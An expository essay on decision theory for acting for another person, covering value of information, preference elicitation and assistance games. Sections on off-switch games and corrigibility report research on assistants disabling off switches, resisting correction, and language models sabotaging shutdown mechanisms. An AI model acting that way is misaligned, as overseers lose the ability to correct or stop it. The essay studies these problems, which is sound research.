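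Ana could use a day's delay in leaving hospital as her unit of utility. She might guess that if her father wants company, he would wait 10 days to go to the home instead of the cottage, and that if he wants quiet, he would wait 20 days to go to the cottage instead of the home. The values in the "quiet" column then double, and the expected utilities are 6 for the home, 8 for the cottage and 9.8 for the guest house, so she books the guest house. She would choose the cottage only if she thought that, wanting quiet, he would wait more than 35 days for it.

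This assumes that a day of waiting is equally bad for him under both hypotheses. A hospital ward is noisy and full of people, so a day there is probably worse for him if he wants quiet, and Ana's figure of 20 days would understate how much he cares. A day of knee pain might be a better unit.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from a blog by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the related idea of rating each action by how good a person would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. All the ratings then come from a single judge, but Ana would still need a reason to think that her father would use the rating scale the same way whichever he wanted.

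### Minimising the largest regret

When an agent has no probabilities it can trust, it can use the minimax regret rule, which doesn't need them. An option's regret under a hypothesis about the person's preferences is how much less utility it gives than the best option under that hypothesis. The agent finds each option's largest regret across all the hypotheses and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

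| | Regret if he wants company | Regret if he wants quiet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: convalescent home | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B: cottage | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: guest house | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule favours the guest house, but it needs a common scale as much as expected utility does. Multiplying the "quiet" column by ten raises the largest regret to 100 for the home and 30 for the guest house but leaves it at 10 for the cottage, so the rule then favours the cottage.

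Ignoring probabilities is sensible only if the agent has none. If Ana were 99% sure that her father wanted company, the home would have an expected utility of 9.9, but under the rule she would still choose the guest house. Adding an option that she doesn't pick can also change her choice. Suppose she adds a cruise, worth 19 if he wants company and −5 if he wants quiet. The largest regret would then be 19 − 7 = 12 for the guest house and 15 for the cruise, but still 10 for the home, so Ana would switch from the guest house to the home.

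### What an answer is worth

Ana could also wait until her father wakes up and ask whether he wants company or quiet. If his answer were certain to be right, she would book the home or the cottage accordingly, and he would get 10 points either way. If she doesn't ask, he can expect 7 points. Decision theorists call the difference, 10 − 7 = 3 points, the value of information of his answer.

He will be groggy, though, so suppose his answer is right only 80% of the time.

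| His answer | Chance of this answer | What Ana then believes | Best booking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% | 86% likely to want company | Home | 8.57 |
| Quiet | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44% | 73% likely to want quiet | Cottage | 7.27 |

If she asks, the expected utility is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8, so the answer is worth 1. She should ask only if the downside of asking, such as disturbing him or risking the booking, is less than that. She has to measure this downside on the same scale as the utilities, so the scale problem affects this decision too. If we multiply the "quiet" column by ten, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 6 instead of 3.

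An answer that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because Ana would book the guest house either way. If he said "company", she would become 69% sure that he wanted it, and if he said "quiet", she would think the two equally likely. Similarly, if all three places serve both tea and coffee with breakfast, she has no reason to ask which he wants, even if she has no idea.

### From one question to an interview

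In the 1970s Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed a theory of adaptive utility, in which people are uncertain about their own utility functions and learn them from experience. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses the same kind of uncertainty in a method for interviewing someone else. The paper applies the method to pregnant women deciding whether to be tested for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome. The two available tests increased the risk of miscarriage. The best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes, but doctors tended to recommend testing to all women over 35.

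The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients, and repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best plan for the patient, given what it knows so far.
2. It estimates how much utility she would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one that is truly best for her. If the loss is small enough, it stops and recommends the plan.
3. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information. Each question offers a certain outcome or a gamble, as Ana did to place the ground-floor flat at 0.6.
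4. It updates the distribution to reflect her answer.

The program asks only about preferences that could change its recommendation, whereas a traditional interviewer would look for the exact point of indifference for every outcome.

Chajewska and colleagues tested it on the utility functions of 51 women from an earlier study. They used four-fifths of the functions to estimate the distribution and treated the remaining women as new patients. Their model had 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping rules, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the best), though the largest was 0.28. The stricter rule required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the largest loss to 0.087.

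The program took its answers from the recorded utility functions, so none of its simulated patients could get tired or misunderstand a question. Scaling every woman's utilities from 0 to 1 also amounts to the zero-one rule, which assumes that the gap between the best and worst outcomes matters equally to all of them.

Boutilier generalised the approach in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning a series of actions when the agent can't directly observe something important, here the person's utility function. Wang and Boutilier developed methods for choosing questions that use minimax regret instead of probabilities. Each answer rules out some utility functions, and the questions chosen are those that should reduce the largest possible regret fastest.

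### Misleading answers and when to stop

Utility questions are hard to answer. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that different ways of asking produce very different utilities for the same person, and that even the order in which an interviewer varies the odds affects the result. Many people give inconsistent answers even after training. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, where traditional interviews always end. The program's questions were usually well away from that point, so they should have been easier to answer.

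A systematic distortion is more dangerous than random error. Suppose a nurse asks Viktor, "You don't want to be all alone, do you?" He might ask for company 95% of the time if he wants it and 70% if he doesn't. An answer of "company" raises Ana's probability that he wants company from 60% to only 67%, so she should still book the guest house. An answer of "quiet" makes her 80% sure that he wants quiet, so she should book the cottage. If she knows how leading the question is, asking it raises her expected utility from 7 to 7.15. If she instead takes both answers at face value and books the home or the cottage accordingly, asking lowers it to 6.9.

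Whether to ask again depends on the first answer. Suppose Ana can ask a second neutral question, and his answer is again right 80% of the time, independently of the first. If he first said "company", she is already fairly sure that the home is the right choice, so a second answer is worth only 0.29. If he first said "quiet", a second answer is worth 1.09, because she is much less sure that the cottage is right. If an answer must be worth more than 0.5 to justify asking, she should stop after "company" but ask again after "quiet".

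An agent that considers only one question at a time may also stop asking too soon. One answer that is right 60% of the time was worth nothing to Ana, but two such answers are worth 0.2 together, because she would book the home if both were "company". If asking each question subtracted 0.05 from that value, she should still be willing to ask both, but an agent looking one step ahead would not ask the first. Chajewska and colleagues accept this limitation because considering every possible series of questions takes too much computation.

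### Language models that ask or act

People often give AI assistants incomplete instructions, and two studies from 2026 test whether value-of-information calculations can help an assistant decide when to ask for clarification. Both use a language model to propose what the user might want, estimate how likely each possibility is, and simulate answers to each candidate question. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

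In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four kinds of task. The assistants had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor, choose a flight for a traveller with a known booking history, and shop for a product from a vague description. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

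Many assistants keep asking until their confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%. At that level, a question that would remove all doubt is worth about 0.1 points in the animal game but about 1 point in the diagnosis. If each question deducts 0.5 points, the assistant should ask only in the diagnosis, and a single threshold can't produce both decisions. In a test that combined the two games and deducted 0.01 points per question, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all tasks and question penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

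*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method, REVOIR, in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences when the user was similar to those in the examples and 56% when the user was of a new kind. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

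REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. This advantage seems to come from the examples, because without them REVOIR only matched that assistant, though it asked about one-eleventh as many questions.

In a second test, assistants had to answer ambiguous factual questions. Assistants that chose questions by how much each would reduce uncertainty gave nearly as many good answers as those using REVOIR, but when run on GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Letting that model reason for longer, without REVOIR, did not help it decide when to ask. At higher reasoning settings, it asked very few questions and its answers improved little.

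Both studies avoided the scale problem by setting the utilities themselves. Dong and colleagues decided that a diagnosis was worth ten animals, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues scored success from 0 to 1 for every user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also used language models to play the users, and have yet to test the method on people with a real task. Human annotators checked 89 decisions by the simulated users to accept or reject an answer, and agreed with 72 of them.

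They also studied what happens if the user can correct the assistant after it acts. Suppose Ana books the home at once, and her father can move to the cottage if he wants quiet, which subtracts 2 points. Her expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. If she asks first, she loses 1 point and gets 9 even if his answer is perfectly reliable. Acting first is better because she troubles him only if she has guessed wrong. If moving subtracted 5 points, acting first would give her only 8, so she should ask.

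In the factual test with a small Llama model, when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct a method's mistakes, REVOIR asked fewer questions than before and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Every other method they compared asked more questions than before.

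## Working alongside the person: assistance games

So far Viktor has mostly supplied evidence and answers, and Ana has made the choices. Once he is out of hospital, they can look at flats together. Ana can suggest a few, and Viktor can linger in some, walk out of others and tell her when she has misunderstood him. Each now has to consider how the other will interpret what they do.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalized this situation as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants, and only the person knows its value. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act. The rest of the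 setup is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that both players' actions affect what happens next.

An assistant in this game helps satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If a robot learns that its owner wants coffee every morning, it should make the owner coffee, not want coffee itself. The game also drops the assumption that the person acts as if unobserved. Someone who wants the robot to make the coffee tomorrow has a reason to make it differently today, for instance by showing the robot where the spare coffee is.

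### Acting in order to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to prove that teaching the robot can be worth a small sacrifice. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects the person to make whatever is worth most right now. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

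| The person makes | Value now | The robot then makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 staples | 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 | 50 of each | 50 × 0.49 + 50 × 0.51 = 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 now by making one of each, but gains 4.1 later. By the same calculation, one of each is the best choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would have no reason to make one of each unless θ were exactly 0.5.

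The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid in which some areas were better than others. A simulated person who did what was best went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. One who chose a route to teach the robot visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations.

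Viktor could similarly teach Ana what kind of kitchen he likes by taking her to see one in a flat he can't afford. But if she doesn't realise that he is teaching her, she may conclude that he is willing to pay the rent. The best pair of strategies in an assistance game depends on both players having coordinated in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

### Letting the person stop the assistant

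Assistance games also give an argument for when an assistant should let the person overrule it. Suppose a program on Viktor's phone has found a flat and can sign the lease for him. It estimates a 60% chance that signing is worth 4 to him and a 40% chance that it is worth −5. The expected value of signing is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, and the value of doing nothing is 0. The program can also show him the lease and let him stop it. If he never makes a mistake, he will stop it exactly when signing would be bad for him, so the expected value of this option is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4.

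*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this formally. If the person always makes the choice that is best for them, letting them decide is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the assistant thinks its action could turn out either well or badly. The assistant then has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if nobody programmed it to. The reason is the value of information, since the person's decision shows whether the action is good for them. An assistant that treated being switched off as a random event would have no such reason.

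People do make mistakes, of course. If Viktor makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, letting him decide has an expected value of

0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e

This is more than the 0.4 from signing at once as long as he is wrong less than about 45% of the time. In an extreme example from *The Off-Switch Game*, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

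The program also has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain.

| Program's estimate that he wants the flat | Value of signing now | Value if a faultless Viktor decides | Error rate at which it should stop deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0% |

If the program is right to be 99% sure, Viktor has little reason to complain, because even if he were wrong only 5% of the time, more than four in five of his refusals would be mistakes. The danger is that the program may be 99% sure without good reason.

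Fixed error rates are a simplification, because people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a person who follows the noisy choice model. If the assistant's beliefs about the value of its action form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

gain from deferring = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × chance of being overruled

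Sensitivity here means how much the person's chance of approving the action rises, on average, as the action becomes more valuable to them. More uncertainty therefore favours deferring, but only if the person's decisions depend on what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics.

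*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if people make mistakes, an assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their utility function. The assistant therefore needs a model that represents this uncertainty, but many machine learning models give only a single best estimate of what a person wants.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the assistant less certain than the evidence justifies strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many options. They also point out that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. If the assistant could learn what Viktor wants by reading his letters, it might do better to disable the switch, read them and decide for itself.

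### When the assistant's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the assistant's beliefs are reasonable. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens when they aren't. In the paper's setup, a person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model of the person is correct and the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that infers what the person wants does better on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

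Disobedience can make things worse when the model of the person's preferences is wrong. Suppose Ana's father wants a landlord who allows dogs, but Ana thinks he cares only about low rent and few stairs. He keeps asking for flats that are worse on both counts than others on her list. No way of weighing rent against stairs explains these requests, so she wrongly decides he is confused and overrules him. In simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually did as well as robots with the correct model.

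Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether each one fits some set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders don't fit, it should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not change that of robots with complete models.

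In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a system protected against some errors will still resist correction when it has others. In one example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong. The faulty program believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about the person's preferences, as the theory recommends, but it expects to do good either way, so nothing the person says will stop it. The program is faulty and the action harmful 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 (0.05 × 50) from the expected value. Since the game can never yield more than 2, the person should expect to lose by playing it.

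Carey then considers a program that must shut down when told to, regardless of what it has calculated. The person can order a safe action worth 1 and shut the program down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But this protection fails if the program can avoid situations where the switch works. Rewarding the program for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. A large reward makes even a program that works correctly shut itself down. A reward equal to what the program would otherwise expect fails if the program can gain anything by avoiding the switch. Carey concludes that obeying a shutdown command should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as that one small module that engineers have verified works, and not on a correct model of everything people value.

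An assistant can also be impossible to correct because it started with the wrong probabilities. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example where a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the person wants the wide shape. The person does want the wide shape and puts a block at the side.

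Someone who wanted the tall shape could have started with either block, and so would put one at the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape rises to

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%

The robot still gives the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put the last one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. The person can't get the wide shape whenever the robot initially gives it a probability of less than one-third.

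Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person is trying to be understood. Someone who wanted the tall shape could make this clear by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the wide one. It then builds the right shape whatever probabilities it started with. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where the person can signal any goal without giving anything up. But the method depends on a shared convention. Someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't know the convention may put a block at the side and get the wrong shape, although a robot that took their actions literally would have helped them build the right one.

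### From toy examples to building houses

Most early assistance games had only a few possible goals, because planning for everything the assistant might come to believe takes an enormous amount of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the person's best strategy again included teaching the assistant.

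*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the computer game Minecraft in which a player builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The game has over 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and each incorrect change loses them 1.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm mostly learned to do nothing, because so many of the blocks it placed early on were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to help. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

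Training the assistant also required simulated people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several ways of imitating them. Simulated players that maximised their reward, including one that approximated the noisy choice model, predicted real players' moves badly and built much too fast. Those trained only to imitate the recordings built too slowly. A simulated player that combined imitation with planning predicted moves fairly well and built at about human speed, so the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

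| Assistant | Blocks the simulated player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built | Real players' rating of its helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

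Building a house from a plan suits the theory well because the players knew exactly what they wanted, their goal never changed, and the assistant could score any house against any plan. Viktor has no such plan for where he will live. The experiment shows that an assistant can handle a vast number of possible goals, but it doesn't show that an assistant can help someone who is still working out what they want.

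Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, where each message is a move and the goal is a hidden description of the user's task. A second language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. REVOIR, the method for deciding when to ask questions, already treats a conversation as an assistance game. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their test of REVOIR more realistic by giving it a model of the user that differed from the simulated users it had to help.

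### Learning each other's habits

AssistanceZero learned from simulated players before it worked with real ones. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a person and an assistant can achieve if they have to learn to understand each other as they go. For example, Viktor might have a remote control with two unlabelled buttons. Each evening he wants a program to turn on the lamp, the radio or the heating. The program sees which button he presses, turns on one of the three, and finds out whether it was right.

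The paper measures how well they do by their assistance regret, which is what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight, would have scored minus their own total score. One rule sets which button Viktor presses for each wish, and the other sets how the program responds to each button. Suppose that over 100 evenings he wants the lamp 50 times, the radio 30 times and the heating 20 times. The best pair uses one button for the lamp and the other for the radio, and scores 80. If he and the program scored 60, their assistance regret is 20.

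With many wishes and buttons, finding the best pair of rules can take too long. If each response satisfies several wishes, the program has to choose one response per button so that the chosen responses together satisfy as many wishes as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. They therefore compare the players' score with 63% of the best score, which is about 51 in the example.

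Their algorithms guarantee that any average shortfall below this lower target shrinks towards zero. Halving the guaranteed limit on the shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or 4 times as many if the two players agree on a code beforehand. The program can use fairly standard learning methods, but the person also has to follow an algorithm, and theirs is harder. Viktor would have to calculate a good pair of rules and change that pair rarely enough for the program to keep up. The program also has to see the reward after every round, whereas a real assistant often doesn't find out how satisfied its user is.

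The guarantee allows Viktor's wishes to change from one evening to the next, but not in response to what he and the program have done. Suppose they did respond, and that in every round he wanted whatever the program was least likely to give him. For each button, the program can give at most one response with a probability above 50%. There are two buttons and three wishes, so there is always a wish that the program has at most a 50% chance of satisfying, whichever button he presses. He and the program would then average at most half a point per round.

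The rarest wish comes up at most a third of the time, so the best fixed rules in hindsight would have averaged at least two-thirds of a point. The regret is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point per round, however long they practise. Half a point is more than 63% of two-thirds, so this example doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee. But with five wishes and four buttons, the best rules average at least 0.8 points, and 63% of that is just over half a point, so the weaker guarantee fails as well.

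People's preferences are unlikely to change in such an awkward way, so an assistant that influences them may still do well. But designers can't rely on the theorem in that case.

### When the person can't compare the options

All these models also assume that the person has complete preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that this assumption can make an assistant less willing to defer. People who have to choose between options they can't compare may choose differently on different occasions. An assistant that assumes their preferences are complete will treat these reversals as mistakes.

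Suppose Viktor picks each of two flats half the time. If he is indifferent, a £10 cut in the rent of one should make him prefer it. If he can't compare them, he may still pick each half the time after the cut. A program built to assume that his preferences are complete and that he likes to save £10 will then attribute his choices to carelessness. If it applied a 50% error rate to the lease, it would sign without asking him, because 50% is above the 45% limit.

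Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual method of training language models on people's comparisons makes this error likely, because raters have to pick one answer even if they can't compare the two. Letting raters say that they can't compare them would be a simple improvement, and would give an assistant less reason to mistake a gap in someone's preferences for carelessness. But it doesn't fully restore the off-switch argument, which relies on the person's decision showing which option is better for them. If Viktor can't compare signing the lease with not signing it, his decision doesn't show this. The program would need another reason to leave the decision to him, such as that he is the one who will live there.

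The paper also proposes that obeying a shutdown instruction should have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. This violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. The paper cites experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Unlike the incentive in the off-switch game, lexical priority would not weaken as the assistant became more confident about what the person wanted.

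But strict priority can also make an assistant useless. If even a tiny reduction in the risk of missing a shutdown instruction mattered more than any task, the program on Viktor's phone might keep checking for messages and never find him a flat. Carey's examples suggest that the rule would also have to stop the assistant from avoiding the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of priority is hard to learn from people's choices, so designers would probably have to build it in.

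## Taking risks for someone else

When Ana compared holding out for Mill Street with signing for the ground-floor flat, she used utilities derived from her father's choices between gambles. They already reflected how much risk he was willing to take. Often an agent knows only how much a person values each outcome, and has to choose an attitude to risk separately.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) describes a patient with a life-threatening condition who values every remaining year of life equally. With treatment 1, the patient loses 2 years for certain. Treatment 2 carries a 10% chance of losing 18 years and a 90% chance of losing none. The expected loss from treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, slightly less than 2. Some patients would still choose treatment 1 to rule out losing 18 years, and many decision theorists now think either choice can be rational.

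### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

We can represent a cautious patient by keeping expected utility and making the utility function concave. Suppose the patient has 20 years left and we set the utility of a lifespan equal to its square root. Treatment 1 then has a utility of √18 = 4.24, which is higher than treatment 2's expected utility of 0.9 × √20 + 0.1 × √2 = 4.17. But the years are all equally valuable to the patient, so the square root combines their value with the patient's caution.

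The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the two apart in a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. The utilities measure only how much the person values each outcome, and a separate function *r* shows how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is

REU = u(worse) + r(chance of the better) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 90% chance of the better outcome has a weight of only 0.81, and the treatments score

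- treatment 1: −2
- treatment 2: −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42

This patient would choose treatment 1, and would find treatment 2 as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain. A patient could be much less cautious and still choose treatment 1, which is the better choice whenever r(0.9) is below 16/18, or about 0.889. Two patients who value every year of life identically can therefore want different treatments if one is more cautious than the other.

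Buchak's theory does not require independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Suppose the patient has only a 10% chance of having the condition and must pick a treatment in advance. Treatment 1 now means a 10% chance of losing 2 years, which scores −2 + 0.9² × 2 = −0.38. Treatment 2 means a 1% chance of losing 18 years, which scores −18 + 0.99² × 18 = −0.36. The patient prefers treatment 2 in advance but will want treatment 1 if the diagnosis is confirmed. The economist Maurice Allais described similar patterns in 1953, and defenders of independence consider them irrational. An agent who defers to the patient has to decide which preference to follow.

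### Whose attitude to use

Thoma distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk an agent should use:

- The agent may use any reasonable attitude, including its own.
- The agent must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, for everybody.
- The agent should use the principal's attitude, as far as it can find out what that is.

Buchak favours deferring to the principal's attitude to risk when the agent knows it, partly because that attitude helps determine which gambles are in the principal's interest. Other philosophers also support deferring, either by appealing to autonomy or by arguing that imposing a different attitude would be paternalistic.

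Luc Bovens disagrees. He thinks an agent can reasonably be more cautious for other people than those people would be for themselves, even if they are rational and fully informed, because the agent has to live with responsibility for the result. Ana might feel she could not let her father lose 18 years because of her choice. Thoma replies that if Ana's distress counts as one of the outcomes, she is no longer choosing purely on his behalf. If Bovens means instead that the attitude to risk is Ana's to choose, it is unclear why she may be more cautious than her father but not more daring.

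*Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* (Makins, 2023) applies the deferential view to medicine. Doctors already defer to how patients value different states of health, both to respect their autonomy and because patients usually know what is good for them. Makins argues that both reasons extend to attitudes to risk, since these also affect what patients would choose. But some patients dislike their own attitude, such as someone who always plays safe and wishes they were braver. Makins therefore wants doctors to follow the attitude that a patient endorses on reflection, even if the patient usually acts on a different one.

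This proposal shares some problems with other appeals to higher-order desires. A cautious patient may wish to be braver only because impatient relatives have told them they should be. Attitudes to risk are also harder to measure than Makins suggests. Makins points to the methods financial planners use to assess their clients, but people's attitudes to risk vary between areas of life. Viktor's answers to a pension questionnaire may be a poor guide to the risks he would take in surgery.

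Thoma thinks much depends on whether people value avoiding risk for its own sake. Suppose a patient would have chosen treatment 1, but the doctor chose treatment 2 and the patient lost no years of life. If caution was only the patient's way of pursuing a long life, they got everything they wanted. If they also cared about not facing a 10% chance of disaster, the doctor deprived them of something they valued, even though the treatment went well.

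Buchak thinks risk attitudes are only ways of pursuing what a person values, but Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley think people can value the chances themselves. If they are right, the usual reasons for deferring to people about outcomes also apply to risk. On Buchak's view, it is harder to explain how the doctor failed to do what was good for the patient. Jacob Nebel and Buchak have proposed that when people with reasonable risk attitudes could rank two gambles differently, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for the patient, whatever the patient's own attitude.

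Respect for autonomy might still require deference, but Thoma doubts that it requires deferring to every habit. Someone who always takes the left of two identical lettuces has no grounds for complaint if a friend buys them the one on the right. Attitudes to risk may matter more than such a habit, because they can be part of a person's character or express a firm resolution. Even so, a cautious person may want a bolder person to act for them.

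Given that possibility, Ana can ask her father how much risk he wants *her* to take for him, as well as how much he usually takes himself. His answer to the first question is a preference about how she should act on his behalf, so she has a reason to follow it whichever account of risk attitudes is correct.

### When the agent doesn't know the person's attitude

If the agent can't find out the person's attitude to risk, Buchak (2017) recommends in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* that it use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She argues that nobody could reasonably blame the agent for being that careful, but a cautious person could blame it for gambling.

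Thoma points out that Buchak doesn't explain this difference, and a change to the example shows why it needs explaining. Suppose treatment 1 takes 3 years from the patient instead of 2, and reasonable attitudes range from r(p) = p to r(p) = p². The most cautious reasonable patient still prefers treatment 1, by 3.42 − 3 = 0.42 years. A risk-neutral patient prefers treatment 2, by 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 years. Under the cautious default, the agent chooses treatment 1, which gives the risk-neutral patient a stronger complaint than the cautious patient would have about treatment 2.

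Lisa Hecht argues that when a gamble is someone's only chance of a minimally decent life, an agent may take it for them without knowing their attitude to risk. Suppose a family needs £10,000 to avoid eviction, and an agent can get them either £4,000 for certain or an even chance of £10,000. The safe option guarantees that they lose their home. Julian Jonker, by contrast, thinks a person's vulnerability gives agents an especially strong reason to be cautious.

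Buchak later defended the default by comparing one person's possible futures to different people. Treatment 2 resembles a policy under which one person in ten loses 18 years and the other nine lose nothing. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might reject that policy, and for the same reason might choose treatment 1 for a single patient.

Thoma identifies two problems with this defence. If the agent should protect the patient's worst possible future, it is unclear why the agent should stop on learning that the patient likes taking risks. The defence may also make Buchak's earlier argument circular, because it uses priority for the worst off to support the cautious default, while her 2017 paper used the default to argue for that priority. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects another part of Buchak's case for this priority, the assumption that people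 choosing principles for society should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) again argues that taking risks for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across many. She uses this connection to develop a general form for principles of risk-taking, covering both known and unknown attitudes to risk, and describes several ways to fill in the details. To meet Thoma's first objection, such a principle would have to explain why knowing a person's attitude to risk changes how much weight their worst future deserves.

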